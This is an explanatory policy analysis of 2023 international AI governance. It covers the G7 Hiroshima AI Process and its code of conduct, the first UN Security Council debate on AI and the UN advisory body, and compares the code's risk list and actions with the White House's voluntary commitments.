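# The G7 Hiroshima AI Process, the first Security Council debate on AI and the UN advisory body of 2023

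## What the G7 and the United Nations can do about AI

The Hiroshima AI Process is joint work on the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems by the Group of Seven (G7), a club of rich democracies. The group's leaders started it at their summit in Hiroshima, Japan, in May 2023. In July, the United Nations Security Council held its first debate on AI. In October, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened a High-level Advisory Body to recommend how the world should govern AI.

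ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, reached 100 million users in two months. In the spring of 2023, well-known researchers and the heads of leading AI companies signed public warnings that later systems might cause a catastrophe, even human extinction.

Governments responded to AI through existing forums, none of which was designed to deal with software. The powers of these forums range from ordering sanctions to publishing a report, and these differences explain much of what the forums produced.

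### The G7 and the OECD

The G7's members are the United States, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Canada. The European Union has participated fully since 1981 but is not counted as one of the seven. The group began in 1975 as a meeting of six governments worried about inflation and a recession brought on by an oil shock, and Canada joined the next year. Russia was a member from 1998 until 2014, when the others suspended it for annexing Crimea. China has never been a member. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G7 Do?*, the seven economies made up about 45 percent of world output in 2025.

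The G7 is not based on a treaty and has "no permanent secretariat or legal status" (Malay Mail, 2026). Each year one government presides, chooses the themes and hosts the meetings. Japan presided in 2023, followed by Italy, Canada and France, and the United States will preside in 2027. Ministers and senior envoys (known as sherpas) negotiate texts during the year, and the leaders then issue whatever they can all accept. Sometimes they can agree on little. The 2025 and 2026 summits both ended without a joint communiqué, and the leaders issued separate statements on single subjects instead.

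G7 leaders' agreements are not legally binding. *The Group of Seven*, published by the Federal Ministry of Health in Germany, a G7 member, says the group's decisions nonetheless carry considerable political weight because of the members' combined economic and political clout, so many other countries look to them. This argument has some force for AI, since the companies that a code of conduct would most need to reach are mostly American. But after the 2023 summit, Laura von Daniels of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs warned that the group's priorities "risk failure" without support from other countries.

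The G7 has no staff of its own, so it uses staff from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly rich countries with a permanent secretariat in Paris. The OECD's Secretary-General attends G7 summits, and its staff help the presiding government if invited. The OECD lists tax, climate and AI among the subjects it helps with. Wyckoff (2023), in slides for a Vienna conference that July, called the OECD the G7's "knowledge partner", which adds continuity and helps with follow-up. He also thought the G7 was well suited to AI because it links working-level officials directly to leaders and brings the United States and the EU together with Britain, Canada and Japan.

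The continuity matters because a new presidency is free to drop its predecessor's project. A secretariat that already has the questionnaires, drafts and contacts makes it easier to keep the project going. On 30 October 2023 the G7 (2023) leaders accordingly told their ministers to finish the wider Hiroshima framework in cooperation with the OECD.

### The Security Council

The Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the UN General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. The UN Charter gives the Council primary responsibility for international peace and security, and in Article 25 all UN members "agree to accept and carry out" its decisions. No other UN body that took up AI in 2023 has a similar power, and neither does the G7. The Council can impose sanctions, such as arms embargoes, asset freezes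 and travel bans, and can authorise military force.

The Security Council's power to make binding decisions is hard to use. A decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it unless it is procedural. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?*, Russia (including the Soviet Union) had blocked 162 resolutions by August 2026, and the United States had blocked 95. Because the United States and China are the leading AI powers and both hold vetoes, the Council could not pass a binding rule on AI against the wishes of either.

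The Security Council can hold a debate, which creates no obligations, much more easily than it can adopt binding measures. The presidency passes from member to member every month, and the president chairs discussions and sets the agenda (Better World Campaign, 2025). One interested government can therefore put a new subject before the Council, as Britain did when it held the debate on AI of 18 July 2023 during its presidency.

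The Council's authority is also limited to peace and security, so to bind states on AI, it would first have to treat AI, or some use of it, as a matter of peace and security. Article 26 of the Charter gives it the further task of drafting plans for "a system for the regulation of armaments", which might cover military AI. Biased hiring software or a shortage of computing power in poor countries would be hard to fit within the Council's authority.

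### The General Assembly and the Secretary-General

Each of the 193 UN member states has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly may discuss nearly anything, but its resolutions on AI, like those on other policy matters, are recommendations to states. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, describes them as non-binding but says they can still reflect the weight of world opinion. Resolutions on important questions, including peace and security, need a two-thirds majority, though member states usually agree on a text in informal talks and adopt it without a vote.

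The Assembly is the more natural place for rights and development. Article 13 of the United Nations Charter requires it to start studies and make recommendations on human rights and on economic, social, cultural, educational and health cooperation. In 2015 it adopted the seventeen Sustainable Development Goals, which cover poverty, health, education and other areas, and which UN members cite when they discuss what technology should do for poorer countries. However, while the Council is dealing with a dispute or situation, the Assembly may not make recommendations about it unless the Council asks.

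The General Assembly also has practical powers, though they are less obvious than the Security Council's. It approves the UN's budget and can set up subsidiary bodies. It cannot tell a government or a company what to do about AI, but it can create an institution that keeps working after the debates end.

The Secretary-General runs the UN's staff but has no authority over governments. Guterres could ask experts for advice, and he set up the Advisory Body to do so. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, its 39 members from 33 countries worked for twelve months from 26 October 2023 with a mandate to analyse and recommend. They served in a personal capacity, so members who worked for governments did not commit those governments to anything. States had to take up the body's proposals for them to have any effect.

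### What already existed

Nobody in 2023 started from an empty page. Four earlier efforts come up again and again in that year's texts and speeches.

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), better known as the OECD AI Principles, was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It sets out five principles for anyone who builds or runs AI systems, including respect for human rights, transparency, safety and accountability, and makes five recommendations on national policy. The OECD can adopt decisions that legally bind its members, but its members chose a recommendation, which commits them only politically.

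Also in 2019, the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on inhumane weapons, adopted eleven guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without a person deciding each time. They agreed on little else. The chair of the convention's expert group recorded in *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) that some delegations wanted a binding treaty, some a political declaration, and some no new legal measures.

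Fourteen countries and the EU founded the Global Partnership on AI in June 2020 to bring experts and governments together on practical projects. Their *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (UK government, 2020) placed its secretariat at the OECD. The partnership and the OECD merged their AI work in July 2024.

In November 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. UN News' *193 countries adopt first-ever global agreement on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that the recommendation rules out using AI for social scoring (ranking citizens by their behaviour) and mass surveillance, and links AI to human rights and the Sustainable Development Goals. States apply the recommendation voluntarily.

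The OECD and UNESCO texts devote much more space to fairness, privacy and growth than to weapons or runaway systems, which is not surprising given when officials wrote them.

### 2023 in order

The G7 dates below follow the chronology in CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, which the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, maintains.

- May: G7 leaders launch the Hiroshima AI Process.
- 18 July: the Security Council holds its first debate on AI.
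- August: the leaders of the BRICS countries (then Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) agree at Johannesburg to set up an AI study group.
- 7 September: OECD staff publish the results of a questionnaire to G7 governments, in the OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023).
- 9–10 September: leaders of the G20, a wider group of large economies that includes China, India and Russia, promise "further discussions on international governance for AI", a pledge that the G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024) quotes.
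- 18 October: President Xi Jinping announces a Chinese plan asking all countries to put "equal emphasis on development and security", in the words of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023).
- 26 October: the UN Advisory Body begins its twelve months.
- 30 October: G7 leaders issue guiding principles and the voluntary Hiroshima code for companies that develop advanced AI.
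- 1–2 November: Britain hosts an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, the United States and China among them, and the EU warn of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.
- 1 December: G7 digital ministers agree the full Hiroshima framework, and on 6 December the leaders follow with a statement of their own.
- Before the end of December: the Advisory Body delivers its interim report.

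Eight of the eleven entries fall between September and December, and many of the same governments were involved in several of them. Britain was a G7 member, presided over the Security Council in July and hosted the Bletchley summit in November. Officials were drafting these texts in parallel, so some similarity of wording is to be expected.

### Three kinds of concern, four questions

Diplomats in 2023 discussed AI's dangers and promises together. Guterres's speech, *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), ranges from nuclear weapons to hunger. Separating three concerns makes it easier to see what each forum did about each one.

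Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or worse, either from weapons made with AI's help or from AI systems that escape human control. An example is a model that guides a terrorist group through making a biological weapon. Existential risk is the most extreme form of catastrophic risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Guterres said the malicious use of AI could cause "horrific levels of death and destruction", and noted that the makers of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) had themselves warned of existential danger.

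Human rights concerns about AI cover its effects on people's freedom, equality, privacy and dignity, often in ordinary settings. For example, police might use face recognition to follow a minority around a city, or a lender's software might mark down applicants because of their ethnicity. Guterres said the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights was alarmed that AI can reinforce discrimination and allow new levels of authoritarian surveillance.

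Development concerns are about who benefits from AI. A country with few trained engineers, little computing power and no data in its own languages may be unable to use AI for its hospitals or farms while richer countries pull ahead. Unlike the other two concerns, which involve something done to people, this one is mostly about what people lack.

The line between catastrophic and other AI risks is blurry. An AI-aided cyberattack might leak medical records or shut down a power grid in winter, and whether it counts as a catastrophic risk depends on the scale of the harm.

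For each concern, four questions then apply to whatever a forum produced:

1. Did it name the harm or the need?
2. Did it give anyone a duty to act?
3. Does anyone check whether they do?
4. Does anything follow if they fail?

Neither the G7 nor the UN grades itself this way. The questions are a yardstick made for this comparison, and they are deliberately blunt.

The UNESCO recommendation names specific harms to rights (mass surveillance, social scoring) and makes states responsible for applying it. The check is weak because UNESCO asks governments to report on their own progress, and governments face no penalty for failure because implementation is voluntary. A Security Council sanctions regime is much more binding. The Council names a threat to peace, every UN member must apply the embargo or freeze, a committee of all fifteen Council members oversees the list of targets, and those on it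 lose access to money, travel or arms. Even so, the Council on Foreign Relations observes that targeted sanctions infrequently change behaviour, so a clearly named harm, a responsible party, a check and a penalty do not guarantee success.

A text that does poorly on the four questions may still have been useful. The OECD Principles are not binding, yet the G20's leaders welcomed principles drawn from them within about a month, and in 2024 an OECD review found that governments were using them as a reference in national policy. The OECD was reviewing its own work, but the G20's endorsement is on record, and it included China and Russia, which are not OECD members. Such influence is slow and hard to trace, and the four questions will tend to miss it. They are better at showing whether a government or company could ignore a text without consequences.

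## How the G7 negotiated its AI code in 2023

The G7 took six months to go from planning discussions on generative AI to finishing a code of conduct for the companies that build it. Officials did most of the bargaining in private and the governments published only the results, so the best way to follow the negotiation is to compare the successive statements.

### The ministers at Takasaki and the leaders at Hiroshima

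Japan, which held the G7 presidency in 2023, had pressed the subject of AI for years. At a 2016 meeting of G7 communications ministers, Japan's minister proposed guidelines for AI research and development (上河辺, 2023, *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト*, written for the Japanese foundation JIPDEC). The G7 says the talks that began that year helped lead to the OECD AI Principles.

The G7's digital ministers met in Takasaki, Japan, on 29 and 30 April 2023. Europe was already moving to regulate AI. Italy had taken ChatGPT offline in March while it investigated possible breaches of data protection law, and lifted the ban on 28 April. On 27 April, EU lawmakers had reached a preliminary deal on a new draft of the AI Act, the EU's planned binding law on AI. Japan's industry minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, hoped instead for "agile or flexible governance, rather than preemptive, catch-all regulation",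 according to The Jakarta Post's *G7 should adopt 'risk-based' AI regulation, ministers say* (2023).

The G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2023) was a compromise. The ministers agreed that AI rules should be risk-based, which in practice means stricter where a system can do more harm, but should also preserve an "open and enabling environment" for developers. They accepted that policy instruments "may vary across G7 members". They also planned further talks on generative AI, with governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use as possible topics.

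Three weeks later, at Hiroshima, the leaders acted on this plan by telling ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process through a working group, in cooperation with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (G7, 2023, para. 38). Their communiqué of 20 May kept the ministers' topics almost unchanged, including "governance", "safeguard of intellectual property rights" and "responsible utilization" of the technology. The same paragraph also covers the metaverse, quantum computing and the safety of children online.

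None of the five topics is a catastrophic risk. Elsewhere in the communiqué the leaders reaffirmed the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but their paragraph on disarmament does not mention AI. Existing worries about online platforms, privacy and copyright shaped the agenda much more than AI researchers' warnings that spring.

Japan set up the working group on 30 May and staffed it with the national officials who had prepared the AI part of the Takasaki meeting. It met on 31 May and again on 5 July. The G7's privacy regulators, who meet in their own forum, said in a statement on 21 June that generative AI developers must obey existing data protection laws.

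### What the governments told the OECD

In June, Japan sent the G7 members a questionnaire about generative AI and asked the OECD to analyse the replies. OECD staff wrote their report in July and August. The respondents were the G7 members, so there were at most eight, including the EU.

Every respondent named disinformation, and the manipulation of opinion that goes with it, as a risk of generative AI. According to 上河辺, most also named intellectual property infringement and threats to privacy. In testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca, Canada's privacy commissioner later told parliamentarians that disinformation ranked first, followed by copyright, privacy, and then exaggerated bias and discrimination. Governments hoped the technology would bring higher productivity, more innovation and new businesses, better healthcare and help with the climate crisis.

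Security and safety were also on the list, but their rank is unclear. When G7 ministers (2023) summarised the OECD's findings in September, they named transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and finally "security and safety". The order was not a strict ranking, since transparency came before disinformation, so last place may mean little. Neither the ministers' summary nor the commissioner's top four named a catastrophic risk, so a government worried about one would have had to put it under "security and safety".

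The questionnaire is weak evidence about which dangers were greatest. It recorded what a handful of governments cared about, not how likely or damaging they thought each harm would be, and the OECD called the results "a snapshot in time" from the first half of 2023. It was also not an independent check on the leaders' priorities, because it followed from the topics they had chosen in May, which included disinformation and copyright. It is better evidence of where agreement was easy, since all the governments had dealt with disinformation before and could expect voters to recognise it.

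### Ten draft principles

The ministers met online on 7 September to receive the OECD's report. The meeting ran from 8 to 9 p.m. Japanese time, according to the Japanese Cabinet Office's *Ｇ７広島AIプロセス 閣僚級会合の概要* (2023). An hour is too short for seven governments and the EU to negotiate a detailed text, so officials must have settled nearly all of it beforehand.

The ministers endorsed four pieces of work: the OECD report, guiding principles for everyone involved with AI, a code of conduct for the developers of advanced AI systems, and joint projects. They singled out the code as "one of the most urgent priorities for global society". The principles would come first and the code would build on them with more detailed guidance.

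They also published ten draft principles for developers, which they said the final list "could include". Developers would take safety measures before releasing a system, look for weaknesses afterwards, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, share information, and disclose their plans for managing risk. They would also protect their systems against intruders and disloyal staff, help users recognise AI-generated content, research ways to reduce risks, direct AI towards problems such as climate change and disease, and support technical standards.

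Large AI companies could accept most of these ten without changing their business. The hard question was whether they would be binding.

### Binding law or voluntary promises

The EU wanted to regulate AI by law. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and its executive vice president, Margrethe Vestager, expected a political agreement on it before the end of 2023. The Commission saw a voluntary code mainly as a stopgap. Its digital chief, Věra Jourová, told a forum in Kyoto in October that the code would act as a bridge until regulation was in place, as Foo (2023) reported for Reuters. The Commission also protected the Act from the G7 talks, and Moody's *EC launches survey on G7 principles on generative AI* (2023) notes that the principles were to have no impact on the Act or the negotiations over it.

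Canada's approach to AI regulation was closer to the EU's than to the United States'. According to CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance*, the Canadian government had proposed a bill in 2022 with compliance requirements for high-impact AI systems.

Japan had no plans for statutory rules on generative AI, and its copyright law largely shielded developers of foundation models from claims over training data. *Generative AI*, a report by Malgieri and Kamath (2023) for the Brussels think tank CERRE, classifies the Japanese approach as voluntary, collaborative and led by industry.

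They also describe the American approach as voluntary and industry-led, with rules for government purchasing and protections for civil rights. Leading AI companies had made safety promises to the White House in July, and on 30 October, the day the G7 published its code, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, but by May 2024 CSIS counted nearly 80 draft bills on AI, over 30 of them about reducing its risks.

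Britain also favoured a voluntary approach. Its March 2023 white paper proposed no new AI law for the time being and left existing regulators to apply shared principles in their own fields. Its main diplomatic effort on AI that autumn was the Bletchley summit.

Each camp had a reasonable case. A government that legislates early may regulate the wrong thing. Malgieri and Kamath, who favour advance requirements for powerful models, concede that a technical threshold fixed in law can quickly become obsolete. They also warn that governments may sign "lofty declarations" and never follow through. Companies, too, can drop a voluntary promise when a competitor moves faster.

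The G7 did not resolve this disagreement. In September the ministers wrote that jurisdictions could apply the principles in their own ways, "from legal frameworks, to voluntary commitments", or through a combination. The idea came from a sentence agreed at Takasaki, which the leaders repeated in May and the ministers used again in December. The governments had therefore accepted different approaches before the process had a name, which made the rest of the negotiation much easier. The EU could call the code a complement to its law, as the European Commission did in *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023), while Japan and the United States could treat the same text as sufficient for the moment.

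The code gave governments nothing new to do at home. G7 members spoke instead of "interoperability", meaning that different national rules should fit together well enough for a company to work under several of them. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) later compared AI regulation across the G7 and found a high degree of interoperability with the code. That is an achievement if it saves companies from contradictory demands, but the code had to be general to suit both the AI Act and Japan's guidelines, and very different rules can easily be compatible with general principles.

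### From ten principles to eleven

Malgieri and Kamath write that the G7 developed its principles and code from "EU and US drafts", but they do not say who wrote which part. Their account fits Table.Media's *G7 agree on code of conduct for AI* (2023), which reported, citing government circles, that the members reached agreement while Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, was in the United States to coordinate AI policy. Japan chaired the process, but the main differences to resolve were between Europe and the United States.

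On 13 October the European Commission opened a public survey on a new draft, the G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* (2023). The draft was addressed to universities, civil society and public bodies as well as companies. The Commission asked how important each principle was, what was missing, and how compliance might be monitored.

The list had already grown from ten principles to eleven when the Commission opened its survey, as EU Reporter's *Commission gathers views on G7 Guiding Principles on generative Artificial Intelligence* shows. The survey therefore cannot have produced the eleventh principle, although ANSA's *G7 reaches agreement on AI code of conduct* (2023) says the final principles were based on the results of a stakeholder survey. At most, the Commission's survey changed the wording, and there was little time for that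 because the leaders issued the finished text seventeen days after it opened.

The table compares the September headings with the final ones, which the G7 ministers reprinted in December (G7, 2023). It leaves out two headings that barely changed, on public reporting and on the world's greatest challenges.

| Subject | Draft, 7 September | Final, 30 October |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing risk | Safety measures before release | Measures throughout development and use |
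| Flaws after release | "Endeavor" to find and reduce vulnerabilities | Find and reduce them, along with incidents and misuse where appropriate |
| Sharing information | Responsible sharing | Sharing and reporting of incidents |
| Risk policies | Develop and disclose | Develop, implement and disclose |
| Security | Invest in cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders | Invest in and implement these, with physical security added |
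| Marking AI content | Watermarks or similar techniques | The same, "where technically feasible" |
| Research | Societal, environmental and safety risks | Societal, safety and security risks |
| Technical standards | Develop and align with them | Develop them and adopt them where appropriate |
| Personal data and intellectual property | No principle yet | New eleventh principle on data inputs and protections |

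The September draft had asked developers to disclose their policies and invest in security controls, while the new text asked them to "implement" both. The first change was probably the most useful for reducing catastrophic risk, because a dangerous model can do harm before its release, for instance if someone steals it or it behaves unexpectedly in testing. The drafters also added security to the list of research priorities and dropped environmental risk. Elsewhere they added loopholes such as "where appropriate".

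The new eleventh principle dealt with the concerns that had ranked second and third in the OECD questionnaire. It calls for "appropriate" protections for personal data and intellectual property, after the ministers promised in September to keep considering data protection and copyright. EU lawmakers were adding copyright duties to the AI Act, while Japanese law gave developers wide freedom to train on protected works, and both could describe their own rules as appropriate.

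The code's headings do not mention weapons or loss of control, which the G7 covered in the detailed text under the first action. In the introduction to the final principles, the G7 declared some systems "not acceptable", including those that facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights. This resembles the AI Act's category of unacceptable risk, but the Act would ban such systems, whereas the G7 said only that organisations "should not" build or deploy them. The G7 used stronger language about states, which "must abide by their obligations under international human rights law", though those obligations already existed.

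On 30 October the leaders welcomed both documents and called on developers to commit to the code.

### The December framework

The ministers met online once more on 1 December and endorsed what they called the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework. It has four parts:

1. the OECD report on generative AI;
2. the guiding principles, now extended to everyone involved with advanced AI;
3. the code of conduct for developers;
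4. joint projects.

In the second part, which was the main novelty, the ministers applied the eleven principles to anyone who designs, deploys, provides or uses advanced AI, "when and as relevant and appropriate", and said that users of open-source systems were not exempt. They also added a twelfth principle, that people and organisations should improve their own and others' digital skills and share information about new risks. The twelfth may be the only principle everyone can follow, since ordinary users can do little about insider threats, for example.

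Of the ministers' concerns, disinformation received the most practical support. They backed the Global Challenge on Trust in the Age of Generative AI, a joint effort by the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, UNESCO and others to test ideas for countering it. They also welcomed planned projects at a new Global Partnership centre in Tokyo.

The G7 planned to use 2024, under Italy's presidency, to win over more governments and companies, publish a list of organisations that had committed to the code, and draw up a proposal for "monitoring tools and mechanisms". At the end of Japan's presidency, the G7 had named many harms and asked developers to act on them, but had not yet decided how to check whether they did.

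The ministers called the result "the first successful international framework" to combine guiding principles and a code of conduct for advanced AI, and proof that democracies can act quickly. The G7 did move faster than the EU, whose proposed AI Act was more than two and a half years old and still under negotiation when the ministers met in December. But the G7's text was not binding, which made it much quicker to agree.

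### Who took part and who did not

Non-members were present mainly at the start. India, Indonesia and Ukraine sent representatives to the ministers' meeting at Takasaki. The leaders of eight non-members came to the Hiroshima summit: Australia, Brazil, Comoros, the Cook Islands, India, Indonesia, South Korea and Vietnam. Several also represented international groups, including Comoros as chair of the African Union and India as chair of the G20. But the working group consisted of officials from G7 members, only G7 members answered the questionnaire, and the September meeting that produced the ten principles included only the G7, the EU, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. China and Russia took no part at any stage.

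Seven rich democracies were writing rules that they hoped the whole world would follow. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 18 October opposed the formation of "exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI development. China had an obvious interest in making this complaint, but other countries also had grounds for it. Governments in Africa and South Asia would be using systems built under the code, and their citizens would bear some of the harm if it failed, yet these governments had no vote on the wording and did not receive the questionnaire.

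In response, the G7 leaders told ministers on 30 October to consult governments, academics, civil society and companies "in the economies beyond, including developing and emerging economies". They also spoke of closing digital divides. Japan had planned to gather views from outside the group at the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting it hosted in Kyoto in October.

There is a decent argument for starting with a small group, which can finish a text that others can then adopt if they like, as the G20 did in 2019 with principles drawn from the OECD's. Negotiating with China and Russia from the start might have produced nothing by December. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) observes that the United States in particular has long preferred to work on AI through the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership because it values cooperation with like-minded democracies.

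The wider consultation came late, and in 2023 the G7 mostly offered outsiders the chance to endorse finished texts. The leaders ordered the consultation in the same statement that welcomed the principles and code, and the December work plan described outreach to partner governments as a way to "broaden support" for them. The ministers promised to keep both documents under review and to continue consulting, so outsiders could still hope to influence a later version.

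## What the Hiroshima code of conduct asks of AI developers

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is an eight-page document that companies, universities, charities and public bodies may all endorse. It has an introduction and eleven numbered actions, each with a one-sentence heading and some guidance. The G7 did not define "advanced AI systems" beyond mentioning generative AI and the most advanced foundation models (large models that developers train once and adapt to many uses), so developers largely decide for themselves whether the code applies to them. Habuka and Socol de la Osa think the G7 probably left the term loose so that the code could keep up with the technology.

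The eleven guiding principles have almost the same headings as the code but less detailed guidance. For example, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* does not list specific risks. The principles are firmer than the code about training data. The G7 wrote in the principles that developers' transparency about datasets "should also be supported", while in the code it listed transparency as one of several measures developers could take.

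### The eleven actions

Action 1 of the code asks developers to test their systems throughout development, especially before release, and to reduce the risks they find. Both their own staff and independent outsiders should do the testing, partly by red-teaming, in which people try to make a system fail or do harm. Developers should also keep records of their datasets and decisions so that someone can trace a fault later. Action 2 asks them to keep looking for weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release, and to address what they find. The G7 suggests paying outsiders who report flaws.

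Actions 3, 4 and 5 are about disclosure. Developers should publish a report with every significant new release, covering what the system can and cannot do, its likely effects on safety and society, and the results of red-teaming (3). They should share information with other developers, governments, academics and civil society about incidents, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards (4). They should write, apply and publish policies for managing risk, and train their staff to follow them (5).

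Action 6 covers security, above all the security of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. Developers should therefore store them securely, limit who has access and watch for disloyal staff. Under Action 7, developers should mark AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, where this is technically feasible. The mark should identify the service or model but need not identify the user.

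The code asks developers to prioritize research on safety, security and social harms (Action 8) and the development of systems that address the climate crisis, global health and education (Action 9). They should also help write international technical standards and adopt them where appropriate (Action 10). They should manage the quality of their training data to limit bias, keep systems from revealing confidential information, and respect privacy and copyright (Action 11).

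The code lists eleven actions, more than its content needs. In *G7 Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct on Artificial Intelligence*, the law scholar Sanchez-Graells merged Actions 1, 2 and 5 into one principle of risk management and kept 3, 4, 6 and 7. On this reading, Actions 8 and 9 are mostly aspirations, Action 10 asks companies to write technical standards, which they already do, and Action 11 restates existing law as a request. That seems right for 9 and 11 but a little harsh on 8, since safety research is expensive and competition gives companies reasons to skimp on it.

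### The seven risks in Action 1

Most of what the G7 said about catastrophic risk is in the guidance to Action 1, which lists seven risks for developers to consider when testing a system.

1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A system might make it easier for someone to design, acquire or use one, and the G7 specifically mentions non-state actors, which would include terrorist groups. This is catastrophic risk in its plainest form.
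2. Offensive cyber capabilities. A system might find weaknesses in software and help people exploit them. The G7 adds that the same skill is useful for defence, so developers may want to keep it. The risk is catastrophic only if the attack is large enough.
3. Risks to health and safety. These include what happens when a system uses tools, controls physical equipment or interferes with critical infrastructure such as a power grid. Again, much depends on the scale.
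4. Self-replication, or training other models. A system that could copy itself to other computers would be difficult to switch off, which makes this the nearest item to a loss of human control. The second half is harder to interpret. Developers routinely use one model's output to train another, so the G7 presumably did not mean that all such training is dangerous, but it gave no hint of where the danger starts.
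5. Risks to society, communities and individuals. The examples are bias, discrimination and breaches of the law, including privacy law. These are human rights concerns.
6. Threats to democratic values and human rights, with disinformation and harm to privacy as examples. Privacy therefore appears twice.
7. A chain reaction, in which one event has considerable effects on "up to an entire city", an entire field of activity or an entire community. The G7 gave no example, but a failure that spread from a power company to hospitals and water supplies would fit.

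None of the seven is about development, which the G7 left to Action 9.

The G7 did not mention extinction in the code. The largest harm it described was to a city or a whole field of activity, and it left out the scenario that most worries researchers who do talk about extinction, in which a capable system pursues goals that its makers did not intend. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, therefore went too far when it read the lines on weapons and self-replication as a "tacit endorsement" of the view that AI may threaten humanity's existence.

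EU legislators soon repeated the G7's list almost word for word, including the phrase "entire city", in the preamble to the AI Act, which became law in 2024 (the passage is reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 110*). They credited the list to "international approaches" and added an item at the front, on deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

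### What the G7 took from the White House

On 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, which intended from the start to build on them internationally. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), officials promised to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the administration had already consulted twenty countries, including the other six G7 members, and wanted the commitments to "support and complement" the Hiroshima AI Process.

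Inflection's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, published the day the code came out, says the code builds on the July commitments and extends them beyond the United States. The code's wording supports this, particularly in the list of risks.

| Risk | White House, July 2023 | Hiroshima code, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biological, chemical and radiological | Adds nuclear weapons and non-state actors |
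| Cyberattacks | Finding and exploiting weaknesses, with a note on defensive uses | Nearly identical |
| Physical systems | Tool use and control of physical systems | Adds health, safety and critical infrastructure |
| Self-replication | Models that copy themselves | Adds training other models |
| Bias and privacy | Societal risks, such as bias and discrimination | Adds breaches of law, including on privacy |
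| Democracy and human rights | Not listed | Disinformation and harm to privacy |
| Chain reaction | Not listed | Harm to as much as a whole city |

The G7 kept all five risks the White House had listed, expanded four of them and added two. The new material covers both catastrophe (nuclear weapons and chain reactions) and rights (disinformation and privacy law).

As the list of risks grew longer, developers were asked for a weaker commitment to address them. In July, companies said they would "give significant attention" to the risks. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) added the qualifier "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". In October the G7 dropped "significant" and asked developers to devote attention to the risks "as appropriate". The weaker wording is understandable, because some of the September companies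 did not mainly build models and the G7 was also writing for universities and public bodies. But the qualification also applies to the handful of developers whose models might be dangerous.

The other commitments also carried over, some with additions and some with looser wording.

| Subject | White House, July 2023 | Hiroshima code (action) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming for major public releases | Testing at several points, not only before release (1) |
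| Flaws found by outsiders | Companies will set up bounties, contests or prizes | Developers might consider them (2) |
| Public reports | Capabilities, limits, safety tests and societal risks | Adds risks to human rights (3) |
| Sharing information | Dangerous capabilities and attempts to evade safeguards | Adds incidents (4) |
| Security | Unreleased model weights | Adds algorithms, servers and datasets (6) |
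| Marking AI content | Audio and visual content | Any content, where feasible (7) |
| Research | Bias, discrimination and privacy | Adds democratic values, disinformation and copyright (8) |
| Global challenges | Climate, cancer and cyber threats | Climate, health and education (9) |

The White House text had no separate commitments on risk policies (5), technical standards (10) or data protection (11), though companies did promise in it to work with standards bodies.

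The White House published promises made by named companies, whereas the Hiroshima code is a request from governments to AI developers in general. The two texts therefore use different verbs.

### "Should", "encouraged" and "commit"

The introduction describes the code as "voluntary guidance", and the code usually says what developers "should" do. It rarely uses the stronger word "commit", which appears in Action 1 for attention to the seven risks and work on reducing them, in Action 6 for managing security weaknesses, and in Action 8 for research. Governments chose this wording, but developers commit to nothing until they endorse the code. The G7 only encourages bounties, labels on chatbots, shared research, data quality and safeguards for copyright.

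Even the stronger requests ask developers to act only "where feasible", "as appropriate" or in proportion to the risk. Matching precautions to risk makes sense, since a university's language model does not need the security of a nuclear laboratory, but Sanchez-Graells points out that the G7 gave no method for assessing risks or sorting them into levels. Two developers could therefore find the same capability in their models, rate its risk differently, and both follow the code.

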